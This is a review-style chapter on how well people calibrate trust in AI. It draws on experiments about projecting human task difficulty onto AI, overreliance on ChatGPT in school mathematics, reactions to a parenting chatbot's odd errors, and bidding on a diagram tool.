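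The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original question and three close variations. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved the original. They tested 18 models in November 2026. The table gives each model's accuracy on a single attempt and its chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematics and rule-following | All 16, vision |
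|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models now beat the typical person on a single attempt. The researchers didn't apply the much stricter 16-attempt standard to people. Someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right would get four separate questions all right only 68% of the time. The low scores therefore matter mainly to a user who needs an AI to be right every time, or who assumes it will always be right because the task is easy.

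The failures fit Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. Across 19 types of task, human and AI accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the models tended to do worse where people did better. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

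That correlation probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers accepted a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. Where models rarely fail, question writers may have needed trickier questions, which would also be harder for people, and this alone could produce a negative correlation. The correlation also compares people and models on different sets of questions. It is good evidence that human difficulty can be a bad guide to AI difficulty, but not that the two are negatively related for tasks in general.

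*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap in July, on 85 visual puzzles that included counting regions and tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores may already be out of date.

When tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI, and vice versa, mistakes about people and mistakes about AI can add up. On an easy counting task, someone who slightly underrates other people might also assume that any AI can count, and both errors would encourage overreliance. On a hard logic problem, the same person might overrate other people and underrate the AI, and both errors would encourage underreliance. Judging AI difficulty by human difficulty does less harm when the two are similar.

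### What a calibrated user needs to know

To apply the decision rule, a user needs to know how often the AI and the person it would replace each succeed at this kind of task. The AI's success at a similar task is weaker evidence than it seems. When one of the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' test failed any question in a group of four, it usually failed only one. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models gave 78 wrong answers to that question and 11 to the other three combined.

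AI models' difficulty ratings are an unreliable guide to which tasks they can do. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. The ratings identified the very hardest tasks but were otherwise only weakly related to whether the models succeeded. Models are also poor at estimating what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of exam question difficulty had a correlation of only 0.34 with how hard students found the questions, and the models agreed with one another more than with the students.

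Users also can't safely rely on their own sense of what is easy for people. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 original questions they had judged easy for anyone without special knowledge. Only 80% of people's answers were correct, and a reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to the people rather than to badly written questions.

An accurate belief about an AI can quickly become outdated. Zhou and colleagues recall that early language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. That was sensible then, but anyone who still avoids AI for mathematics badly underrates it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues likewise warn that a new model can bring any task inside the frontier, so consultants can infer little from the brand task about what to do with AI today. Performance also depends on a model's settings. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5's 16-attempt score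 was 35% with little reasoning and 68% with the maximum.

A single new version of an AI model can change whether a person or the AI is the better choice. The people in Kelly and colleagues' test were 90.8% accurate. On one attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 was 85.7% accurate and Claude Fable 5.2 was 93.4% accurate. Someone who had correctly learned to prefer a person for these questions would now be wrong to do so, even though people had not become worse at them.

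## School mathematics: beliefs about people and ChatGPT on the same questions

To tell whether someone would choose wrongly between a person and an AI, we need to know how often each succeeds at the same task and how often people think each succeeds. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) collected all four figures for school mathematics in *Human Learning about AI*. Participants' errors about people and about ChatGPT both favoured choosing ChatGPT for easy questions and people for hard ones.

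### Judging an AI like a pupil

Dreyfuss and Raux start from how people judge other people. A teacher who sees a pupil solve a quadratic equation assumes that the pupil can also add fractions. The teacher treats mathematical ability as one quantity, θ, and the difficulty of a question as another, δ. Together they determine the chance of a correct answer, p(θ, δ). This *ability model* makes three assumptions:

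- More ability never lowers the chance of success.
- More difficulty never raises it.
- A success is a stronger sign of high ability if the task is hard, and a failure is a stronger sign of low ability if the task is easy.

In symbols, the third assumption compares a higher ability θ′ with a lower one θ, and a harder task δ′ with an easier one δ:

p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)

(1 − p(θ′, δ′)) / (1 − p(θ, δ′)) ≥ (1 − p(θ′, δ)) / (1 − p(θ, δ)).

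(The paper prints the second inequality the other way round, but that would make failures on hard tasks the stronger sign of low ability, which contradicts its own predictions.)

Suppose a strong pupil gets 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 88% and 12%. A teacher meets a new pupil who is equally likely to be either. If the pupil fails an easy question, the chance that the pupil is strong drops from 50% to 14%, but if the pupil fails a hard question, it drops only to 36%. Answering an easy question correctly raises the chance to 53%, and answering a hard one correctly raises it to 81%.

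This works well for people, and exam designers use similar models to score tests. *Human projection* is the further assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty,

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1. If 80% of people fail a question, the AI fails it 20% of the time and λ is 0.5, a user expects the AI to find it as hard as a question with a 50% failure rate.

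Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by modeling a user who first guesses that tasks are as hard for AI as they are for humans, then gets a noisy impression of how hard they actually are for AI. The noisier the impression, the more weight the user should give the first guess, and the higher λ is. Moore and Healy's quiz takers similarly averaged their expectations and their evidence. Projection can therefore be a sensible response to knowing very little about AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist on calling it a bias.

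The model predicts that people will expect an AI to do worse on questions that are harder for humans. It also predicts that they will lose more confidence in the AI when it fails an easy question than a hard one, and gain more when it solves a hard question than an easy one.

### What people believed

The questions came from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren. Dreyfuss and Raux selected 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions, most of them for fourth and eighth grade and the rest for the end of high school. Adults answered the questions online, with an average of about 41 people answering each one. The researchers also asked ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5) each question once.

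ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right and people got 67%. People's success rate ranged from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the questions to 21% on the hardest tenth. ChatGPT missed about one question in five at every level of difficulty, so how hard a question was for people did almost nothing to predict whether ChatGPT would miss it.

In December 2023, 222 new participants made predictions about a randomly chosen person, and 911 others made predictions about ChatGPT. They tried each question themselves, then stated the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered it correctly. They earned more for accurate predictions. Neither group heard about the other, so participants had no reason to exaggerate or play down a contrast between people and AI.

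On average, participants thought that people answered 64% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 80%. Both estimates were close to the actual rates, so trust in ChatGPT might have seemed well calibrated in a survey that asked only for overall impressions. But participants misjudged how much accuracy changed with difficulty. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, their confidence fell by 6.7 points for other people and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate beliefs would have fallen by 10 points for people and hardly at all for ChatGPT.

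Participants underrated people on easy questions and overrated them on hard ones, which is the hard-easy effect. They overrated ChatGPT on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. Their confidence predicted fairly well which questions people would get right, but it was nearly useless for ChatGPT. When a participant was 10 points more confident about one question than another, people's success rate was about 5.8 points higher, but ChatGPT's was only 0.6 points higher.

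Only a few dozen people answered each question, so chance probably inflates the errors about people. Juslin and colleagues argued that it did the same in the original hard-easy experiments. This noise would also make participants seem to rely less on human difficulty than they did, so it can't explain why their confidence in ChatGPT fell so much on hard questions.

Confidence in ChatGPT fell only half as fast as confidence in people, and the reason is less clear. Participants may have projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT only in part, or they may have projected it fully but thought machines are better at mathematics, so even hard questions seemed manageable. Dreyfuss and Raux favour the second explanation, at least as part of the answer. Among the most optimistic tenth of those who judged people, confidence fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost as slowly as for ChatGPT.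 But this comparison is weak, because anyone who gives high figures for nearly every question will show a slow decline, whatever their reasoning.

The second prediction also held. Participants estimated the chance that a person or ChatGPT would answer a hard question correctly, saw how that same person or ChatGPT had done on a different question, and then estimated again. The results imply that seeing ChatGPT solve a hard question raised confidence by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one, and that seeing it fail an easy question lowered confidence by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. The corresponding differences for people were about 16 and 11 points. These inferences were mistaken for ChatGPT, because a failure on an easy question was no more informative about its overall accuracy than a failure on a hard one.

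### Where the choice flips

The table shows the four figures for the easiest and hardest questions. The belief figures are approximate, and ChatGPT's true figure is its overall accuracy.

| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| People, believed | 85% | 30% |
| People, true | 95% | 21% |
| ChatGPT, believed | 90% | 65% |
| ChatGPT, true | 82% | 82% |
| ChatGPT's believed advantage | +5 points | +35 points |
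| ChatGPT's true advantage | −13 points | +61 points |

On the easiest questions, the two errors add up to 18 points in ChatGPT's favour, enough to turn a true disadvantage of 13 points into an apparent advantage of 5. These beliefs would therefore lead people to rely on ChatGPT too much. On the hardest questions, the errors are larger, adding up to 26 points against ChatGPT, but they wouldn't cause underreliance because its true lead was so large that people would still choose it.

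Participants expected ChatGPT to beat a random person at every level of difficulty, so anyone with these average beliefs would choose it for every question. But a person was the better choice on questions that more than about 82% of people answered correctly. Fewer than half the questions were that easy, since 76% of people answered the median question correctly.

The predicted mistake of choosing ChatGPT over a person required both underrating people and overrating ChatGPT. Someone who knew that people get 95% of the easiest questions right, but believed ChatGPT gets 90%, would correctly choose a person. So would someone who knew that ChatGPT gets 82% but believed people get 85%. These margins are only 5 and 3 points, however, and participants' beliefs varied widely around the averages of 90% for ChatGPT and 85% for people.

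People could instead rely too little on a different AI. Suppose they misjudged other systems by as much as they misjudged ChatGPT. On the easiest questions, they would wrongly prefer any AI to people if its true accuracy was between 77% and 95%. On the hardest questions, they would wrongly reject any AI with a true accuracy between 21% and 47%. If they misjudged only people, these ranges would shrink to between 85% and 95% and between 21% and 30%. Projection therefore nearly doubles the range of AIs that people would use too much on the easiest questions, and almost triples the range they would use too little on the hardest.

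### Why projection leads to all or nothing

The reasoning so far applies to each question separately. But someone who uses an AI repeatedly also learns from its results, and the ability model affects what they learn.

Suppose a firm knows how well its staff do on easy and hard tasks. It projects human difficulty fully (λ = 1) and uses the same function p for staff and AI. Greater ability means a higher chance of success at every level of difficulty, so the firm must expect the AI to do better than its staff on every task if it thinks the AI has more ability, and worse on every task if it thinks the AI has less. It can't conclude that the AI is better at the hard tasks and worse at the easy ones.

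Using the AI only for hard tasks is therefore unstable. Suppose the staff succeed at 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, and the AI succeeds at 66% of both. The firm tries the AI on hard tasks, sees it do nearly three times as well as the staff, and infers that the AI is more capable overall. The firm then gives the AI the easy tasks too, although the staff are better at them.

The firm does not notice its mistake even after it sees the AI's results on easy tasks, because it can explain those results only by choosing a single level of ability. If p is the S-shaped logistic curve that exam designers often use, the level that best fits a 66% success rate on both kinds of task implies 90% on the easy ones and 42% on the hard ones. Both figures are wrong, but they are higher than the staff's, so the firm continues to use the AI for everything.

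With this curve, the firm keeps using the AI for everything as long as the AI's two success rates add up to more than the staff's. Here the AI's total is 132 and the staff's is 101. An AI that succeeded at 55% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones would total 95, so the firm would drop it completely, even though it nearly doubles the staff's success rate on hard tasks. A firm that never tries an AI gets no evidence about it, so it can stay pessimistic indefinitely. In the model, people adopt AI too late as it improves, and then use it for too much.

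*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports the central assumption. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

### Sixty decisions

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the all-or-nothing prediction with the same success rates as in the example. They divided mathematics questions into an easy set and a hard set. People got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% right in both sets. The best strategy was to use a person for the easy set and the AI for the hard one.

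Participants made 60 choices between a random person and the AI, 30 for each set. They saw whether their pick had answered correctly and earned three cents for each correct answer. They then made a final choice between people and the AI for ten more questions from each set, with more money at stake. Both options took the same effort because participants never had to solve or check anything, so a wish to save effort can't explain a preference for the AI here.

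The researchers showed half the participants an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as though someone were typing them. The other half saw a "black box" AI with no human features. Earlier research suggests that people treat machines more like people when the machines look human, so the researchers expected more projection with Morgan.

With Morgan, 34% of the 59 participants chose the AI for both sets, compared with 15% of the 58 with the black box. The best choice was more common with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%). Choosing the AI for both sets would still yield an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for choosing people for both.

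Participants also estimated the success rates before the 60 choices and again afterwards:

| | People, easy | AI, easy | People, hard | AI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 78% | 66% | 23% | 66% |
| Morgan, before | 75% | 89% | 53% | 79% |
| Morgan, after | 72% | 71% | 48% | 70% |
| Black box, before | 74% | 75% | 49% | 63% |
| Black box, after | 69% | 61% | 42% | 65% |

By the end, participants' average beliefs about the AI were within about 5 points of the truth, but they still overrated people on the hard set by 19 to 25 points, even though they had seen an example at the start of a hard question that only 28% of people got right. One reason is that they gave most of the hard questions to the AI, so they saw a random person attempt only seven to nine of them. People who correctly hand hard tasks to an AI get few chances to see how badly other people do at them, just as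 a firm that never tries AI never learns about it.

That error did no harm, because the AI looked better on the hard set anyway. Errors about the easy set mattered more. After 60 choices, participants with Morgan thought people and the AI were about equally good at the easy set, but people were actually 12 points better. About half of that error came from underrating people and half from overrating the AI, and correcting either would have led participants to rate people clearly higher. Participants with the black box underrated people even more, but they also underrated the AI, so the two errors partly cancelled out and they still rated people above the AI.

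The black box may have reduced projection, as the researchers intended, or it may only have made the AI less impressive, since participants expected less of it from the start on both sets. The difference in full adoption barely changed when Dreyfuss and Raux allowed for these first expectations, which counts against the second explanation. Evidence from a larger group who took an earlier version of the experiment also counts against it. In that group, participants who expected Morgan to do well on easy questions also tended to expect it to do well on hard ones. With the black box this link was much weaker, and by the end it was no longer clearly different from zero.

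That earlier version had 150 participants with Morgan and 159 with the black box. The black box again reduced full adoption, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Many participants seem to have misjudged which set was harder for people. Dreyfuss and Raux then repeated the experiment with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school", and the figures of 55% and 73% come from this smaller group. Choices improved only when participants knew which questions people find hard. This hints that beliefs about what people find hard matter, but the researchers did not assign the labels at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

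### How far the results reach

The most obvious limit of these findings is the AI tested. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the 414 questions to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. GPT-4 got about 98% of the easiest questions right, compared with about 95% for people, and remained well ahead of people on the hardest. Giving GPT-4 every question would therefore have been the right choice, however badly someone misjudged human performance. Newer models do well on much harder exams, so school mathematics is no longer a good test for this kind of overreliance. Overreliance remains possible on tasks like counting objects in pictures, where some strong models still make mistakes that few people would.

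Projection isn't always a mistake. Bard's success rate fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty, almost exactly as participants expected of ChatGPT. Someone with those beliefs would have been far too optimistic about Bard overall but right about how much worse it did on harder questions. People seldom know whether an AI will follow this pattern, and in 2023 the participants had little experience to judge from, since only about a quarter of those who judged ChatGPT had ever used an AI.

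Mathematics may also be unusual, because people expect machines to be good at it. Dreyfuss and Raux found a related pattern with a parenting chatbot. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) extends the link between beliefs and choices to grammar, travel and questions about images. In all three, participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to delegate to it. The link was strongest for grammar and weakest for images, where most people already delegated. These results concern beliefs about the AI, so they don't show whether beliefs about people have the same effect.

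The mathematics experiments leave that question open too. Dreyfuss and Raux measured beliefs about people but did not vary them at random. The belief experiment also used separate groups for people and ChatGPT, so no participant compared the two. The figures show that underrating people on easy questions could lead someone to choose AI, but they don't establish that this happens.

### Predicting what people and AI choose

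Many decisions that people might delegate have no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) studied choices about money, where the best option depends on what the person wants. In January 2025, they asked 300 Americans to make nine choices and then predict what an AI would choose on behalf of a human user. The AI was GPT-4o, and participants earned a bonus for predictions close to its average choice.

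In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead. Four of the problems show the difference:

| Problem | GPT-4o, actual | GPT-4o, predicted | Other people, actual | Other people, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
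| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 49 | 32 | 20 | 24 |
| Tokens staked on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 12 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 51% | 55% | 56% |
| Guessing two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 24 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each gains by not cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated far less often than people did, which participants didn't expect. Their average predictions about other people were nearly perfect in several problems. The two groups differed somewhat in age and background, so the exact figures aren't strictly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap in accuracy.

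Participants also expected GPT-4o and other people to share their preferences. Those who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. In the second experiment, such participants predicted that other people would give about 5.5 more. Across the nine problems, participants projected their preferences onto GPT-4o almost as strongly as onto other people. Those who used AI often were no better at predicting its choices.

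He and colleagues use a simple model to show how such errors could lead people to delegate too much. A user can make a standard choice without studying the problem, put effort into studying it, or hand it to an AI. The user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice and what they want. Suppose the standard choice brings an average loss of 1 and the AI's choices are 2 units from the ideal, a loss of 4. A user who notices only 15% of the 2-unit distance, roughly the middle of the range in the experiment, expects a loss of 0.09. They will delegate unless the effort of studying the problem counts as an even smaller loss. If they delegate, they will lose four times as much on average as with the standard choice.

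A better AI can make such a user worse off. Suppose another user notices only half of how far off the AI is. If the AI is 2.2 units off, they expect a loss of 1.21 and stick with the standard choice or study the problem. If an update brings the AI to within 1.8 units, they expect a loss of 0.81 and may start delegating, but their true loss is 3.24. This result comes from the model, since the experiment measured only predictions and didn't let anyone delegate.

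In this model, participants are wrong only about the AI. Telling them what other people choose would probably have helped little, because their beliefs about other people were already accurate on average. Individually, generous participants expected too much generosity from others and selfish ones too little, but these errors largely cancelled out across the group. In mathematics, participants tended to err in the same direction on a given question, so averaging didn't remove the error.

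## Chatbots and diagrams: what people infer from an AI's successes and failures

In the mathematics experiments, people lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one. That loss of confidence may lead them to stop using a good AI because of a few mistakes that no person would make. Researchers have tested this with aids for spotting targets, a parenting chatbot and a tool that draws diagrams, and their results don't all agree.

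### Mistakes a person would not make

Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson published an early test in 2006, in which participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one study, the aid missed easy targets for one group and hard targets for the other. In another, it erred either on hard trials only or on both hard and easy ones, and its errors on easy trials were either misses or false alarms. In both studies, people whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the hard trials, where they most needed help. They also performed worse overall.

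Human projection would explain this, since people would expect an aid that misses an obvious target to have little chance of finding a hidden one. But errors on easy trials are also easier to notice, because people can see the target themselves. On a hard trial, they may not know whether the aid was right. Unless people are told the answers, an aid that fails only on hard trials will seem more accurate than one that fails just as often on easy ones.

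People may also expect machines to be nearly perfect, so that any error they notice surprises them. In three experiments in 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues compared how nearly 275 students relied on automated and human aids. The students rated the automated aids more highly than the human ones but were more likely to wrongly reject them. The researchers suggested that people hold machines to a standard of perfection that they don't apply to one another. If so, an error reduces trust in a machine more than in a person, whether the task was easy or hard. Projection instead implies that errors on easy tasks reduce trust in a machine more than errors on hard ones.

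Some of the team's earlier experiments compared an aid directly with the person using it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a soldier was hiding there. They gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Afterwards, they had to choose whether to use their own answers or the aid's for ten random trials, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

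These students had seen their own scores and the aid's, so not knowing the scores can't explain their choice. They may have doubted the figures or expected to improve. In one of the experiments, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people judge an aid's reliability against a standard, and here the standard was the students' view of their own ability.

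The order also mattered. In a similar experiment, the students saw the aid's answer first. They were wrong on 27% of the trials where the aid was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The researchers took this as a sign of overreliance and thought people were using the aid's answer as a shortcut. But even sensible use of the aid would lead to more mistakes when it was wrong, so these rates alone don't prove that the students relied on it too much.

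### A parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux studied mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. At the time, Dewey compared each user's question with a stock of prepared questions, using a mathematical measure of text similarity, and showed the prewritten answer to the closest match. Staff had checked all the answers, so when Dewey failed, it usually gave good advice about something else.

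Some of these failures look much stranger than others. When one parent asked for the best car seat, Dewey explained where in the car to install one. When another asked almost the same question, it discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a distracted person might give the first, while hardly anyone would give the second.

If the adviser were human, the stranger mistake would be stronger evidence that the adviser is poor. Suppose a good adviser gives a useful answer 90% of the time, a near miss 9% of the time and a bizarre answer 1% of the time, while a poor adviser's rates are 50%, 30% and 20%. Someone who initially thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor should put the chance of a good one at 23% after a near miss and 5% after a bizarre answer. Dewey's mistakes don't indicate its quality in the same way, because its measure can rate a text about baby food brands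 as close to a question about car seat brands, however odd the match seems to a person.

To separate how reasonable an answer seemed from how useful it was, Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which parents had asked the same question and Dewey had misunderstood it both times. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were. Another estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs whose answers were about equally useless but differed in how reasonable the mistake seemed. The average estimated chance that a reasonable person would make the same mistake was 29% for the more reasonable answers and 20% for the less reasonable ones, so neither kind seemed very human.

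The main experiment, in the summer of 2024, involved 905 people in the United States who had children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Each read three useful answers and then two useless ones. A random half saw the more reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones. After every answer, they estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated how much they trusted it. At the end, they chose between a link to Dewey and a link to more than 500 parenting articles.

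Confidence fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger among people who saw the less reasonable mistakes. After the first useless answer, they rated Dewey's accuracy about 14 percentage points lower than the other group did. Their drop in trust was also 75% larger. When choosing a link, 49% of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question.

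Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so they couldn't both be right about its accuracy. The effect on the choice of link is also fairly convincing, because the researchers assigned the mistakes at random and participants made a real choice. The evidence on later use is much weaker, because it comes from about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other, and the researchers could count only those who used Dewey from the same internet address.

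The less reasonable answers may also have seemed less useful. Their average usefulness rating was slightly lower in all five pairs, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. No single difference was statistically significant, and Dreyfuss and Raux allowed for usefulness in their analysis, but only about 26 parents rated each answer. The researchers had also warned these raters that some answers might look useful at a glance, whereas they told participants in the main experiment only that quality might vary and to read carefully. Some participants may have skimmed an answer about where to install a car seat and missed that it didn't name a brand, but the reference to baby food would have been obvious even to them.

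The experiment therefore shows that the kind of mistake an AI makes can affect whether people use it, but it doesn't show that beliefs about human performance are responsible. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't ask participants how often a human adviser would make mistakes, and the alternative to Dewey was a list of articles.

### Bidding to use a diagram tool

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested errors on easy and hard tasks more directly and got a different result. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

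Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the descriptions themselves. A success earned them 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed 60% of the time and doesn't mind risk should bid 30 cents.

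More errors led to lower bids, but by less than the error rates would suggest:

| Failures seen, out of 10 | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool keeps succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid an average of 23 cents for the tool after seeing it make errors on easy diagrams, and 25 cents after seeing it make errors on hard ones. The estimated difference was about 1 cent before rounding, which could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference, because they thought that strange errors would make the tool seem less predictable and that people would therefore pay less for it.

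Errors on easy tasks did lower people's stated expectations more than errors on hard tasks. But the questions measuring those expectations were about AI in general, such as whether it makes people more productive, not the diagram tool. The effect was small, and the researchers tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. In a test for an effect in either direction, the result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

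### Do the two experiments conflict?

Bids are an insensitive measure of belief. When the tool failed five times instead of once, its success rate was 40 points lower, which would have lowered the value of using it by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. The 5-point difference between easy and hard failures in the mathematics experiment would be worth 2.5 cents here. If bids responded to that difference as weakly as they did to the number of errors, they would differ by less than 1 cent. This experiment had a good chance of detecting a 5-cent difference, but not a difference of less than 1 cent.

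Projection might also not show up in this experiment because everyone saw the same ten diagrams. Moving the failures from hard diagrams to easy ones therefore also moved the successes from easy diagrams to hard ones, and under projection these two changes roughly cancel out. In the earlier example of the strong and weak pupils, a new pupil who fails an easy question and solves a hard one has a 41% chance of being strong, compared with 39% for one who solves the easy question and fails the hard one.

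These two figures are almost the same, and with the logistic curve they would be identical. Under that curve, only the number of correct answers matters for judging ability when everyone takes the same test. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the tool should therefore bid about the same in both groups. The parenting experiment didn't have this problem, because both groups saw the same three useful answers and only the failures differed. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw only one result before revising their estimates.

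The same reasoning may help explain the older finding about target-spotting aids. People can see that an aid has missed an obvious target, but they may not be able to tell when it has found a hidden one. If so, they hold easy failures against the aid but give it no credit for hard successes. Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, told participants the result of every attempt and then gave them a summary, so hard successes were as visible as easy failures.

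In their explanation, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between two things that might affect reliance. *Alignment* is how well the AI's pattern of successes and failures matches what a user expected, and *clarity* is how sure the user is about what the AI can do. A calculator is very unlike a person, since it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, but people know this and rely on it without hesitation. The experiment presented the diagrams in order of rising or falling difficulty, so both patterns of failure were easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept strange errors as long as the pattern is clear. They propose testing this with failures that are harder to predict, such as ones triggered by unusual characters in a label.

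That is a sensible idea, but their experiment can't confirm it because clarity was about the same in both groups. There is some evidence that expectations matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no significant difference. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and although they corrected for making many similar ones, the result still needs repeating.

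The diagrams also differed less in difficulty for people than the words "easy" and "hard" suggest. A diagram with seven boxes and a fork takes longer to draw than one with three boxes in a row, but few people would get either wrong. Participants may therefore have seen even a failure on the hardest diagram as a mistake no person would make.

The null result is therefore good evidence that people don't pay much less for an AI just because its successes and failures come in an unusual pattern, but it is weak evidence against projection. The experiment also didn't offer a human as an alternative to the AI, since participants who didn't use the tool kept their money.

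### Generalising from one answer to another

In these experiments, researchers decided in advance which tasks counted as similar and which as easy. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) instead studied how people use an AI's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer any other correctly. They describe this with a *human generalization function*, which takes a question, the AI's answer to it and a second question, and gives the chance that people think the AI will answer the second question correctly.

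They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, chemistry, moral philosophy and logic puzzles. In each example, a participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people kept their estimates. An AI's answer about a television comedy, for example, doesn't affect what they think of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those as the survey went on.

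People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT told them apart correctly 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 60% for a method that used only whether the AI's answer was correct. BERT also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. In one example, as projection predicts, an AI's correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to change people's beliefs about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them doubt it.

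Vafa and colleagues also tested whether these inferences are more accurate for people than for AI. Participants judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether each came from a person or a language model. Their confident predictions of success and of failure were both right more often when the answers came from people. This fits the idea that people judge AI by rules about human ability, but the human answers came from only 15 people, and two topics are too few to generalise from.

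### How a better AI can do worse

When people choose what to use an AI for, their inferences about what it can do affect how well it performs in practice. Suppose AI 1 correctly answers every question that AI 2 does, and some others. AI 1 must do at least as well as AI 2 on any fixed set of questions, but Vafa and colleagues prove that it can do worse when people choose the questions. If AI 1 fails at least one question and AI 2 answers at least one correctly, people might use AI 1 only for a question it fails and AI 2 only for a question it gets right, so that AI 1 scores 0% and AI 2 scores 100%.

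The proof shows only that this can happen, using an extreme case. Vafa and colleagues also give a more realistic example. One AI can do only arithmetic. A better AI can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the better AI solve the harder problems may assume it can do all of mathematics.

Whether the better AI leaves this user worse off depends on how well they can do calculus alone. Suppose they have 100 questions of each kind and can answer 70% of the calculus questions themselves. With the weaker AI, they hand over only the arithmetic and get 240 of the 300 questions right. With the better AI, they hand over everything and get 200 right. But if they could answer only 30% of the calculus questions, they would get 160 right with the weaker AI and still get 200 with the better one, so the better AI would help them despite their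 mistake.

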